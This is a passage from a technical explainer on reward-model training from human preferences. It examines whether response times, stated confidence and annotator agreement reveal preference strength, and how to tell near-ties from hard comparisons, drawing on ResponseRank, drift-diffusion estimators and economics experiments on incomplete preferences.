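|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | 4 seconds | 1.7 |
| 2 | C over D | 6 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 | F over E | 9 seconds | 0.9 |
| 4 | H over G | 14 seconds | 0.5 |
| 5 | Anchor | none | 0 |

The *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, gives the probability of this order. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each step the chance that an item comes next is the exponential of its score difference divided by the sum of the exponentials for all items still left. The first comparison has probability

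exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + exp(1.0) + exp(0.9) + exp(0.5) + exp(0)) = 0.41.

The next three steps have probabilities of 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62. The whole order therefore has a probability of 0.043, and the loss is −ln(0.043), or about 3.15.

If the reward model had assigned the same four differences in the opposite order, with 0.5 for the fastest comparison and 1.7 for the slowest, the loss would be 5.03. The Bradley–Terry loss is 1.30 for both orders, because both sets of scores predict all four choices correctly and with the same overall confidence.

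The anchor encodes which option won. Every comparison has to rank above the anchor's value of 0, so training pushes the differences towards positive values. Without the anchor, the model could satisfy the ranking with four negative differences, which would mean the annotator preferred the losing answer every time. If a stratum contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to exp(r) / (exp(r) + 1), the Bradley–Terry model.

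Comparisons are ranked only against others in the same stratum, but one reward model scores all of them, so training it on one annotator's strong preferences also affects its scores for other annotators' comparisons.

Two kinds of error remain. Within a stratum, a slow choice always counts as a weak preference, so the database answers still rank near the bottom with the thank-you notes. Sorting by text length helps only if the long pairs are the difficult ones. The method also treats the recorded choice as correct. If an annotator skims the database answers and quickly picks the one with the destructive command, her mistake ranks near the top, and training pushes the bad answer's score far above the good one's.

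### ResponseRank on simulated times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tried the method on small artificial problems, each with 50 training comparisons in five strata. They multiplied the response times in each stratum by a random factor, so some simulated annotators were several times slower than others. They generated the data in three ways: without noise, with noisy choices and separately generated noisy times, and with a DDM. The table shows how often each method predicted new choices correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

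| Method | No noise | Separate noise | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank without strata | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry trained on all 50 comparisons with 61 to 83 percent of that number, or roughly 8 to 20 fewer. The gain in accuracy was smallest, at 1.4 percentage points, with the drift-diffusion model (DDM), whose response times followed the true order of preference strengths least closely.

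They also measured how well each method recovered preference strength, by correlating the sizes of the estimated and true utility differences. ResponseRank raised this correlation from 0.53 to 0.67 without noise, and from 0.50 to 0.56 with the DDM. Response times therefore improved estimates of preference strength as well as predictions of choices, though the improvement was again smaller with the DDM, which is the model psychologists use.

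The bottom rows of the table show that adding response times can reduce accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the times, accuracy fell about nine percentage points below Bradley–Terry, because training on a meaningless ranking forces the scores into an order that the preferences don't have. Ignoring differences in speed between annotators also left accuracy below Bradley–Terry, by about four to six points.

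Discarding the exact response times lowered performance comparatively little. When all simulated annotators worked at the same speed, a regression on the exact times could use the formula that had generated them. It reached 83.2 percent on the noise-free data, against 81.5 percent for ResponseRank, which does not use the exact times.

### Recorded times on language-model answers

Kaufmann and colleagues then used recorded response times from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of language-model answers judged by 227 annotators. Each pair received four annotations, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. To imitate a typical dataset, the researchers drew one of the four choices at random for training. They left out ties, which made up 26 percent of annotations and were the clearest direct evidence of indifference in the data.

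Each reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random splits of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that measures whether reward models score good answers higher than bad ones.

| What determined the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the four annotators | 55.6 |
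| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Nothing (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Recorded response time | 47.2 |

Rankings based on recorded response times and rankings drawn at random both scored about five points below Bradley–Terry. The half-point difference between them is well within the margin of error. With this method, the response times provided no detectable information about preference strength.

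On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, the version with response times got 72.4 percent right, Bradley–Terry 70.9 percent, and a version with random rankings 72.2 percent. Bradley–Terry had started to overfit on its third pass through the data, and adding any ranking, even a meaningless one, reduced the overfitting a little. When the researchers stopped Bradley–Terry after two passes, it reached 74.2 percent. Without the random rankings, the first two results would have looked like a modest success for response times, so tests of response times on recorded data should include a version with shuffled or random times.

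Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the problem was how response time was measured. The recorded time covered everything an annotator did for a pair, which included choosing an answer, rating the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating the strength of her preference and giving reasons. If a strong preference takes 5 seconds to decide and a near-tie takes 10, but the time for everything else varies with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the near-tie will have the longer recorded time in only about 52 percent of comparisons. The recorded times would then hardly reveal the pattern the DDM predicts, even if the decisions followed it perfectly.

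This explanation is plausible but untested, because checking it would require a dataset that times the choice separately. Reading time could also be the cause. The researchers compared times only within the same annotator and the same one of eight text-length groups, and they allowed texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. If the groups were equally wide, each covered a range of about 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. At 200 words a minute, reading times within a group could differ by 30 seconds, six times the gap between the strong preference and the near-tie. A third possibility is that difficulty varied so much between pairs that response time was a poor measure of preference strength even within these groups. Timing the choice separately would fix the first problem, and separate reading screens would fix the second, but neither would fix the third.

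Stated strength did better than response time, but its gain of 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Annotators could only choose "slight" or "clear", and the method can't rank two comparisons with the same label. Because "slight" was more common, a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label and counted as ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence against stated strength in general, since a finer scale would have let the method rank more comparisons against each other.

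Agreement between annotators was the only signal with a clear benefit, a gain of 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues gave a clear preference a weight of 1 and a slight one a weight of 0.5. They subtracted the weights against the chosen answer from those in favor, then divided by four, the number of annotators. If three annotators clearly prefer the chosen answer and the fourth slightly prefers the other, the agreement score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. The score therefore includes the stated strength of preferences as well as agreement. The gains came mainly on questions about safety and mathematics, and on questions with several equally correct answers.

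The reward model trained with annotator agreement matched Bradley–Terry's final score using about 30 percent fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations, so a company would pay for 2.8 times as many annotations in total. That makes sense only if pairs are scarce or the company collects several annotations per pair anyway. Response times would be far cheaper to collect, so their failure here matters. A low agreement score is also ambiguous, because people can split evenly over a near-tie, a hard comparison or a matter of taste.

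### The average preference of anonymous annotators

Disagreement over taste also causes errors in methods that model response times correctly. In the earlier example, sixty people value option A 1 unit more than B and forty value B 3 units more than A, so B is worth 0.6 units more on average. If everyone has a boundary of 1 and a drift equal to their utility difference, the mean choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1, is 0.059, and the mean decision time is 0.590. Their ratio is 0.10, which favors A. Minimizing either the orthogonal loss or the general loss estimates this ratio, so both methods would wrongly favor A, however much data they had.

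If a dataset identifies its annotators, researchers can estimate each person's preference separately and take the average. Many datasets don't identify them, and some annotators contribute only one answer. Echenique and colleagues show that researchers can still use response times to recover the average utility difference in such data.

They look for a weight w(t) that depends on the decision time, such that a person with drift u has an average weighted choice of exactly u:

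mean of c · w(t) = u, for every possible u.

If such a weight exists, averaging c · w(t) over everyone gives the average drift, regardless of how preferences vary in the population. In the example, this is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Choices alone can't give the average drift, because each person has one vote, however strong their preference. Someone with a drift of 3 has a mean choice of 0.995 and someone with a drift of 1 has a mean choice of 0.762, so a preference three times as strong counts for only about a third more.

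They prove that for a known boundary a there is exactly one smooth weight with this property:

w(t) = Σ (b²/t − 1) · exp(−b²/(2t)) / Σ ± b · exp(−b²/(2t)).

Here b runs through a, 3a, 5a and so on, and the signs in the denominator alternate, starting with plus. For fast answers the weight is close to a/t − 1/a. With a boundary of 1, it takes these values:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
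| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Fast choices get much more weight than slow ones, which count for almost nothing. When the data cover many different pairs of options, a linear regression on the options' features can use these weighted choices instead of the usual labels to estimate how much weight the population places on each feature on average.

The method still needs to know the boundary. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, whose frequency depends mostly on how far the evidence has to travel and only slightly on the drift. They calculate the average of exp(−λt) over all answers, called L(λ), for a large number λ. With λ = 10, an answer after 0.1 time units contributes 0.37 and one after 1 time unit contributes almost nothing. As λ grows, −ln L(λ) / √(2λ) approaches the boundary. A version that combines two values of λ gets there sooner:

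a ≈ (ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

For the hundred people in the example, whose true boundary is 1, at λ = 10 the first formula gives 0.65 and the second gives 0.93. A larger λ would in principle be more accurate, but it relies on rarer answers and so needs much more data.

The method relies on the fastest answers, so it is sensitive to non-decision time. If every recorded time is 0.1 units too long, the estimated boundary rises from 0.93 to 1.60. Subtracting too much non-decision time is also risky, because an answer that appears to take 0.1 units instead of 0.2 has more than twice the weight. Echenique and colleagues describe an adjustment for non-decision time in an appendix, but for long texts a team would still need to measure reading time separately.

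### What a shared boundary assumes

The estimates also require everyone to have the same boundary. Suppose the forty people who prefer B are twice as cautious as the others, with a boundary of 2, while the software uses a boundary of 1 for everyone. Their answers take longer, so each of them counts as preferring B by only about 0.8 units instead of 3, and the estimated average favors A by about 0.28 units. Earlier research found that caution differs between people and is fairly stable across tasks, so this is a realistic concern. Echenique and colleagues discuss it and propose adjustments.

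Differences in signal quality have a similar effect. A database engineer may find answers about databases easy to evaluate and have twice the drift of a colleague who cares just as much, so the method will count her preference as twice as strong. That might be useful if she is also more likely to be right, but the result is then no longer an average of what people value.

ResponseRank, by contrast, can handle annotators with different speeds and boundaries, but it requires a record of who gave each answer so that it can put annotators in separate strata. It also doesn't compare preference strengths between people directly. A company that identifies each annotator by a random code instead of a name could use either method and check whether the annotators' boundaries are similar.

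Echenique and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data and on data from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues, in which people chose between payoffs at different dates. In both tests, it performed as well as a version given the boundary, while a method based on choices alone stopped improving when its estimates were still biased. The second test shows a gain with recorded response times, but these payoffs are much simpler to compare than long texts.

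### Adapting to one person from a few answers

An average preference is of limited use to someone who wants answers that suit her own taste. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few of her past comparisons, without further training.

Sun, Xu and Wei prove that their simplified, one-layer transformer can fail to estimate a person's preferences if it sees only choices, even with unlimited examples. Suppose the options differ in a single feature, and the first option always has one unit more of it. A person who gives the feature a weight of 1 has a mean choice of 0.46, and one who gives it a weight of 3 has a mean choice of 0.91. The transformer can only multiply the mean choice by a fixed number, and a number that gives the correct weight for the first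 person gives 1.96 instead of 3 for the second. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time solves this, because the resulting ratio is proportional to the weight.

Under the paper's Bradley–Terry assumption, logistic regression can recover one person's weights from enough choices, provided the features vary sufficiently. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. The obstacle is the transformer's fixed multiplication, and a network that could compute log-odds would avoid it. The paper reports that adding response times made predictions more robust on both synthetic data and data from human decisions. In practice, response times probably help by making a small number of answers more informative, especially for people with strong preferences, whose choices soon all look alike.

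## Deciding whether a comparison is a near-tie or a hard one

The learners described so far estimate drift, or something proportional to it. When drift is near zero, a team can't learn from more choices and response times whether it has a near-tie, like the thank-you notes, or a hard comparison, like the database answers. The team has to change something about the comparison and see whether the choices change too.

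Telling a near-tie from a hard comparison can take dozens of annotator answers for each pair of options, so a team should first rule out explanations that are easier to check.

1. Show the item to the same people again, days later and with the sides swapped. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, so one reversal means little.
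2. Check whether the people who repeat their choices agree with each other.
3. Read decision time and stated confidence together, comparing each annotator only with her own answers to similar items.
4. If the item could still be either a near-tie or a hard comparison, intervene by helping the annotators or improving one of the options.

Suppose 20 annotators judge an item twice and 60 percent of their answers favor option A. If all of them are wavering, each choosing A 60 percent of the time, about 10 will repeat their first choice. If each has a firm preference and follows it 95 percent of the time, about 18 will. In that second case the split comes from differences between people, which may be a matter of taste. But if the database engineers all choose one answer and everyone else chooses the other, the comparison is probably hard for everyone except the engineers.

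| Choices | Decision time | Confidence | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person consistent, people agree | Short | High | Strong preference, or a fault that everyone overlooks |
| Each person consistent, people agree | Long | Low | Hard comparison that careful people get right, or a moderate preference with a high boundary |
| Each person consistent, people disagree | Short | High | Different tastes or different knowledge |
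| Each person wavers | Long | Low | Near-tie or hard comparison |
| Each person wavers | Short | Low | Near-tie that people notice at once, hard comparison that they give up on, or no attempt to read |
| Each person wavers | Short | High | Skimming, overconfidence on a hard comparison, or a near-tie where people are sure that either option is fine |
| Each person wavers | Long | High | Hard comparison where a different detail seems decisive each time, or tastes that changed between showings |

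A hard comparison is possible in every row where a near-tie is possible. The follow-up statements described earlier narrow the possibilities, unless the annotators overlooked something important.

### Helping the annotator or improving an option

In the earlier table of five cases, the near-tie and the hard comparison both have a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.2, so both start at 59.9 percent. The near-tie has a utility difference of 0.2, while the hard comparison has a utility difference of 1 but a signal quality of only 0.2.

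The first intervention helps annotators evaluate the answers. For the database answers, the software could explain in plain language what each command does. If this triples the signal quality to 0.6, the drift also rises to 0.6 and annotators choose the better answer 76.9 percent of the time. The thank-you notes contain nothing that needs explaining, so with similar help annotators would still choose the better note 59.9 percent of the time.

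The second intervention improves the preferred option by 0.5 units. The near-tie's utility difference and drift both rise to 0.7. The hard comparison's utility difference rises to 1.5, but its drift rises only to 0.3, because annotators have as much trouble seeing the improvement as they had seeing the original difference.

| Change | Near-tie | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.9% |
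| Help that triples the hard item's signal quality | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| Preferred option improved by 0.5 | 80.2% | 64.6% |
| Cash worth 0.5 added to the preferred option | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Boundary doubled | 69.0% | 69.0% |

About 66 answers are enough to tell 80.2 percent from 64.6 percent with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means the test has an 80 percent chance of ruling out a hard comparison when the item is a near-tie, and a 5 percent chance of ruling it out by mistake when the item is hard. The help test needs about 60 answers. Both numbers assume that the team knows which two percentages to expect. Comparing the improved items directly with each other would take about 127 answers on each. Detecting the effect of the improvement from decision times alone would take nearly 400, because single times vary by much more than the difference between the mean times, which are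 0.86 and 0.97 units.

Nobody can judge the same pair 66 times without remembering it, so a team can spread the answers over a group of similar items, or over several people if the first two steps suggest that they waver in the same way. A result from a group of items describes the group and may be wrong for some of the items in it.

The improvement test assumes that the improvement is as hard to judge as the rest of the comparison, which fails when the improvement is cash. If the company attaches a payment worth 0.5 units to one of the database answers, the annotator sees its value immediately, and the drift rises by the full 0.5. Both items then move to 80.2 percent, and the test can't separate them. A suitable improvement to the database answer would be correcting a small mistake in another technical step, and for the thank-you note it could be replacing a clumsy phrase.

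The team may not know which option people prefer, since a 12–8 split could easily favor the wrong one. It can improve the first option for half of the annotators and the second option for the other half. For the near-tie, 80.2 percent of one half and 35.4 percent of the other then choose the first option, a gap of 45 points. For the hard comparison, the shares are 64.6 and 55.0 percent, a gap of 10 points.

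In principle, the team can also use the improvement to calculate the original utility difference. The log-odds of the choices start at 0.4 for both items and rise by 1 for the near-tie and by 0.2 for the hard comparison. Dividing 0.4 by the rise and multiplying by the size of the improvement, 0.5 units, gives the true utility differences, 0.2 for the near-tie and 1 for the hard comparison. The boundary cancels out as long as it stays the same. But the team would have to know the size of the improvement, perhaps from testing it on easy comparisons. And with 66 answers, the log-odds for the hard comparison have a standard error of about 0.26, which is more than the rise of 0.2. The test needs far fewer answers to show that an item isn't a near-tie than to show how large the difference is.

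Another problem is that help may raise people's boundary if it only asks them to take more time. Doubling the boundary moves both items to 69.0 percent, so the near-tie would look like a hard comparison. Response times can help detect this, because doubling the boundary raises the mean decision time from about 1 unit to 3.8, while help that triples the signal quality lowers it slightly, to 0.9. A large increase in decision time therefore suggests that people became more cautious. It could also mean that they were reading the explanation, so the interface should show the explanation on a separate screen first.

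Help could also make a small difference easier to see. If highlighting the changed adjective tripled the signal quality for the thank-you notes, they would also move to 76.9 percent, even though their utilities still differ by only 0.2. Only an exact tie stays at 50 percent regardless of help. The explanation should also cover both answers equally, since annotators may avoid an answer just because the software lists more warnings about it.

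Running both tests guards against some of these mistakes. An item is probably a near-tie if the improvement changes choices but the help doesn't, and probably hard if the help changes choices but the improvement hardly does. If neither changes choices, the item stays unresolved, because the help may not have addressed whatever makes the comparison difficult. If both change choices, the difference between the options may be moderate, or the improvement may have been too easy to see.

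It is often quicker to check a question of fact directly. For example, an engineer who runs both database answers on a copy of the system learns more in an hour than 60 annotators would by guessing. The tests are most useful for matters of taste, which no expert can settle.

### Experiments on indifference and indecision

Economists have studied a closely related problem, whether people can have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that they neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. Incompleteness differs slightly from difficulty, because calling a comparison hard assumes there is a utility difference to find, while someone's preference between two careers might remain incomplete after she has learned everything about both. In either case, a small improvement to one option may leave her undecided, whereas if she were indifferent, it would make her prefer the improved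 option.

Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, ran an experiment with two sessions. People could choose between a sure gain and a lottery with a 50 percent chance of winning, or postpone the choice to the second session. Those who chose immediately got a small bonus. An indifferent person has no reason to wait, so she should pick either option and take the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, likewise let people postpone at a small cost and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

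People may also postpone a choice to keep their options open or because they expect their tastes to change, but these explanations matter less for annotation. If an annotator gives up five cents to look at a pair again tomorrow, she probably expects the extra time to help, and the team can check whether it does. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people's choices between real goods were generally more consistent when they could defer for a small cost than when they had to choose.

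Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had people choose between two urns of 100 balls. They won €15 if they drew a ball of the winning color. One urn had an unknown mix of colors. The other had a known mix, which changed over 21 decisions from 100 winning balls to none, in steps of five. People could choose either urn or answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to chance. Someone who thinks the unknown urn is as good as one with 40 winning balls is indifferent only when the known urn has exactly 40, so she should give this answer at most once.

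Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48 percent gave this answer at least twice. The researchers had excluded 20 others for making clearly inferior choices, but the results were similar with them included. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only 10 percent gave the answer more than once. So closeness in value alone doesn't explain why people gave it repeatedly.

A third experiment was a kind of improvement test that raised the prize for the unknown urn from €15 to €20. Suppose someone believes that this urn has between 33 and 47 winning balls. She can't rank it against a known urn with 45 winning balls at €15, and she still can't at €20, because by her beliefs it could then be as good as a known urn with anywhere from 44 to 63. An indifferent person would have switched to the unknown urn immediately. People again gave the answer repeatedly (2.6 times on average, against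 2.1 at the lower prize, a difference that could be due to chance). They also gave it more often when the known urn had 55 or 60 winning balls, as the theory predicts. The extra €5 was easy to understand, but people got it only if they drew the right color, so its value depended on the same unknown odds.

Some people also leave a choice to chance because they like to hedge. The published version of Cettolin and Riedl's paper, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), adds an experiment to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Among the people whose answers didn't fit standard complete preferences, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third seemed to prefer randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Like Danan and Ziegelmeyer, Cettolin and Riedl drew these conclusions from choices, not from response times or confidence in each choice.

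Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked about indecision directly and also recorded response times. They had 639 people compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could prefer either gamble, rank the two "exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank" them. Software estimated each person's preferences from these answers and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. It ignored the "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to use them when unsure.

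People used "the same" and "don't know" differently. When both gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and less than 1 percent said they didn't know. Overall, 39 percent of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. In another test with 200 people, the researchers hid some of the payments. The share saying "don't know" rose to 36 percent for a pair with two different unknown amounts, and to about half when people also had to work through complicated formulas. In the main experiment, people tended to say "the same" about gambles with similar payments and "don't know" about gambles with less similar payments, which fits the idea that dissimilar options are harder to compare.

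The recorded times were much less informative. People took an average of 8.84 seconds to state a preference, 9.73 to say "the same" and 10.49 to say "don't know", but neither difference from a stated preference was significant at the 5 percent level. In another part of the experiment, the same people had to choose one gamble or the other, as annotators usually do. They took 7.68 seconds on comparisons that they marked "don't know" when they had that option, and 7.59 on those where they stated a preference. The researchers asked how certain people were about the chance of a verb, which is not the same as confidence in each choice. People who were certain of the chance said "don't know" almost as often as those who were not.

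Other people's indecision predicted reversals better. When people stated a preference, they reversed it 14 percent of the time in the forced version. Reversals were most common for the gambles that other people most often marked "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of comparisons. A team could therefore use "can't tell" answers from a few annotators to find items on which the rest are unreliable. The correlation doesn't show that difficulty caused the reversals, since people also reverse their choices on near-ties.

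The experiment closest to the problem of the two items is in *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025). For a prize of 30 Canadian dollars, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger. One pair was two squares, and another was two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Students only had to judge one side of each square to compare them, but they had to consider both sides of the rectangles. They bet correctly 58.1 percent of the time on the squares and 55.3 percent on the rectangles, a difference that could be due to chance.

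Students also stated what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as each bet, and could give a range if they were unsure. These answers affected the students' pay and serve as a measure of their confidence.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bets | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 50 percent | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Median response time | 38.7 s | 48.4 s |

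The ratings and response times separated two pairs that the choices could not. The longer times are hard to interpret because they include setting several sliders, and giving a range may take longer than giving a single number. More fundamentally, neither pair was a near-tie in the sense used here, because the larger shape won the whole prize and the smaller one won nothing, which made the utility difference large for both. Half of the students still valued the two bets on the squares equally. A reward model that treated their answers as ties would have been wrong about the value of the options, even though the students reported their beliefs honestly. People can distinguish "these look even to me" from "I can't put a number on this", but neither statement establishes that the options are equally good.

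### Testing whether a signal helps

Before adding response times or confidence ratings to a learner, a team should check that they improve the result on its own data. The simplest check is to shuffle the signal, refit the model and compare, as in the ResponseRank tests with random rankings. The team should shuffle only within each stratum. If it shuffles times across all annotators, the real times may do better just because they reflect who answered or how long the text was. With 20 different shuffles, a useless signal has only a 1 in 21 chance (about 5 percent) of beating them all.

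The team can also check whether the signal predicts repeat choices. It fits its model on some items, then uses the time or confidence from the first showing of other items to predict whether annotators will choose the same option again. It has to hold out whole items, because a model fitted to other answers on the same item could use them to predict that people will waver. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of the comparisons have a drift of 2 and half have a drift of 0.2. An annotator will then repeat 83 percent of the choices that she made after 0.25 time units, but only 55 percent of those that she made after 2. The team should compare these predictions with those of a model that uses only choices, since a signal can predict repeats well without adding any information to the choices.

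The same test should also work within groups of pairs with similar lengths. Suppose annotators take about 10 seconds on short pairs and repeat 80 percent of their choices, but take 60 seconds on long pairs and repeat 60 percent. Across all pairs, slow answers look less reliable. But if slow and fast answers are equally reliable within each length group, response times give the team no information beyond what it could get from a word count.

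A signal that passes all of these checks may still be useless for telling near-ties from hard comparisons. The two items that start at 59.9 percent have the same repeat rate, 52 percent, so a signal can predict repeats well without telling them apart. To test whether it can, the team can take a random sample of unclear items, run the help test or have experts examine them, and see whether the signal predicted which ones were hard. The sample has to be random because if the team checks only slow items, it won't learn how many hard comparisons people answered quickly.

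### What to do with each verdict

If an item is a near-tie, the team should keep it as a tie. Giving the thank-you notes a soft label of 0.5 trains the reward model to put little weight on the extra adjective. Without such examples, the model may pick up a preference for adjectives from other pairs, with nothing to correct it. Ties are also common enough to be worth recording. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people could choose more than one item from menus of consumer goods, and most revealed at least one real indifference, typically more than three.

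A hard comparison should go back to annotators with better help, or to an expert, and the new answer should replace the old ones. Suppose ten annotators split 6–4, and an expert sides with the majority because the other answer would delete every customer record. If the team adds the expert's choice as an eleventh vote, the better answer gets only 64 percent of the votes and a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.56. The team should also put answers given with help in a separate stratum, since help changes how long people take.

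Some items will stay unresolved because the tests were inconclusive or cost too much to run. Keeping their recorded choices at a low weight is safer than labeling them 0.5, which would treat them as established ties. At a weight of 0.1, ten unresolved answers have about as much influence as one ordinary answer, so they can still add up if they agree. The low weight does not correct for a fault that most annotators overlook. Unresolved items will also probably be concentrated in long technical texts, which leaves the reward model little to learn from there. If a third of the database pairs stay unresolved, the team needs more database engineers.
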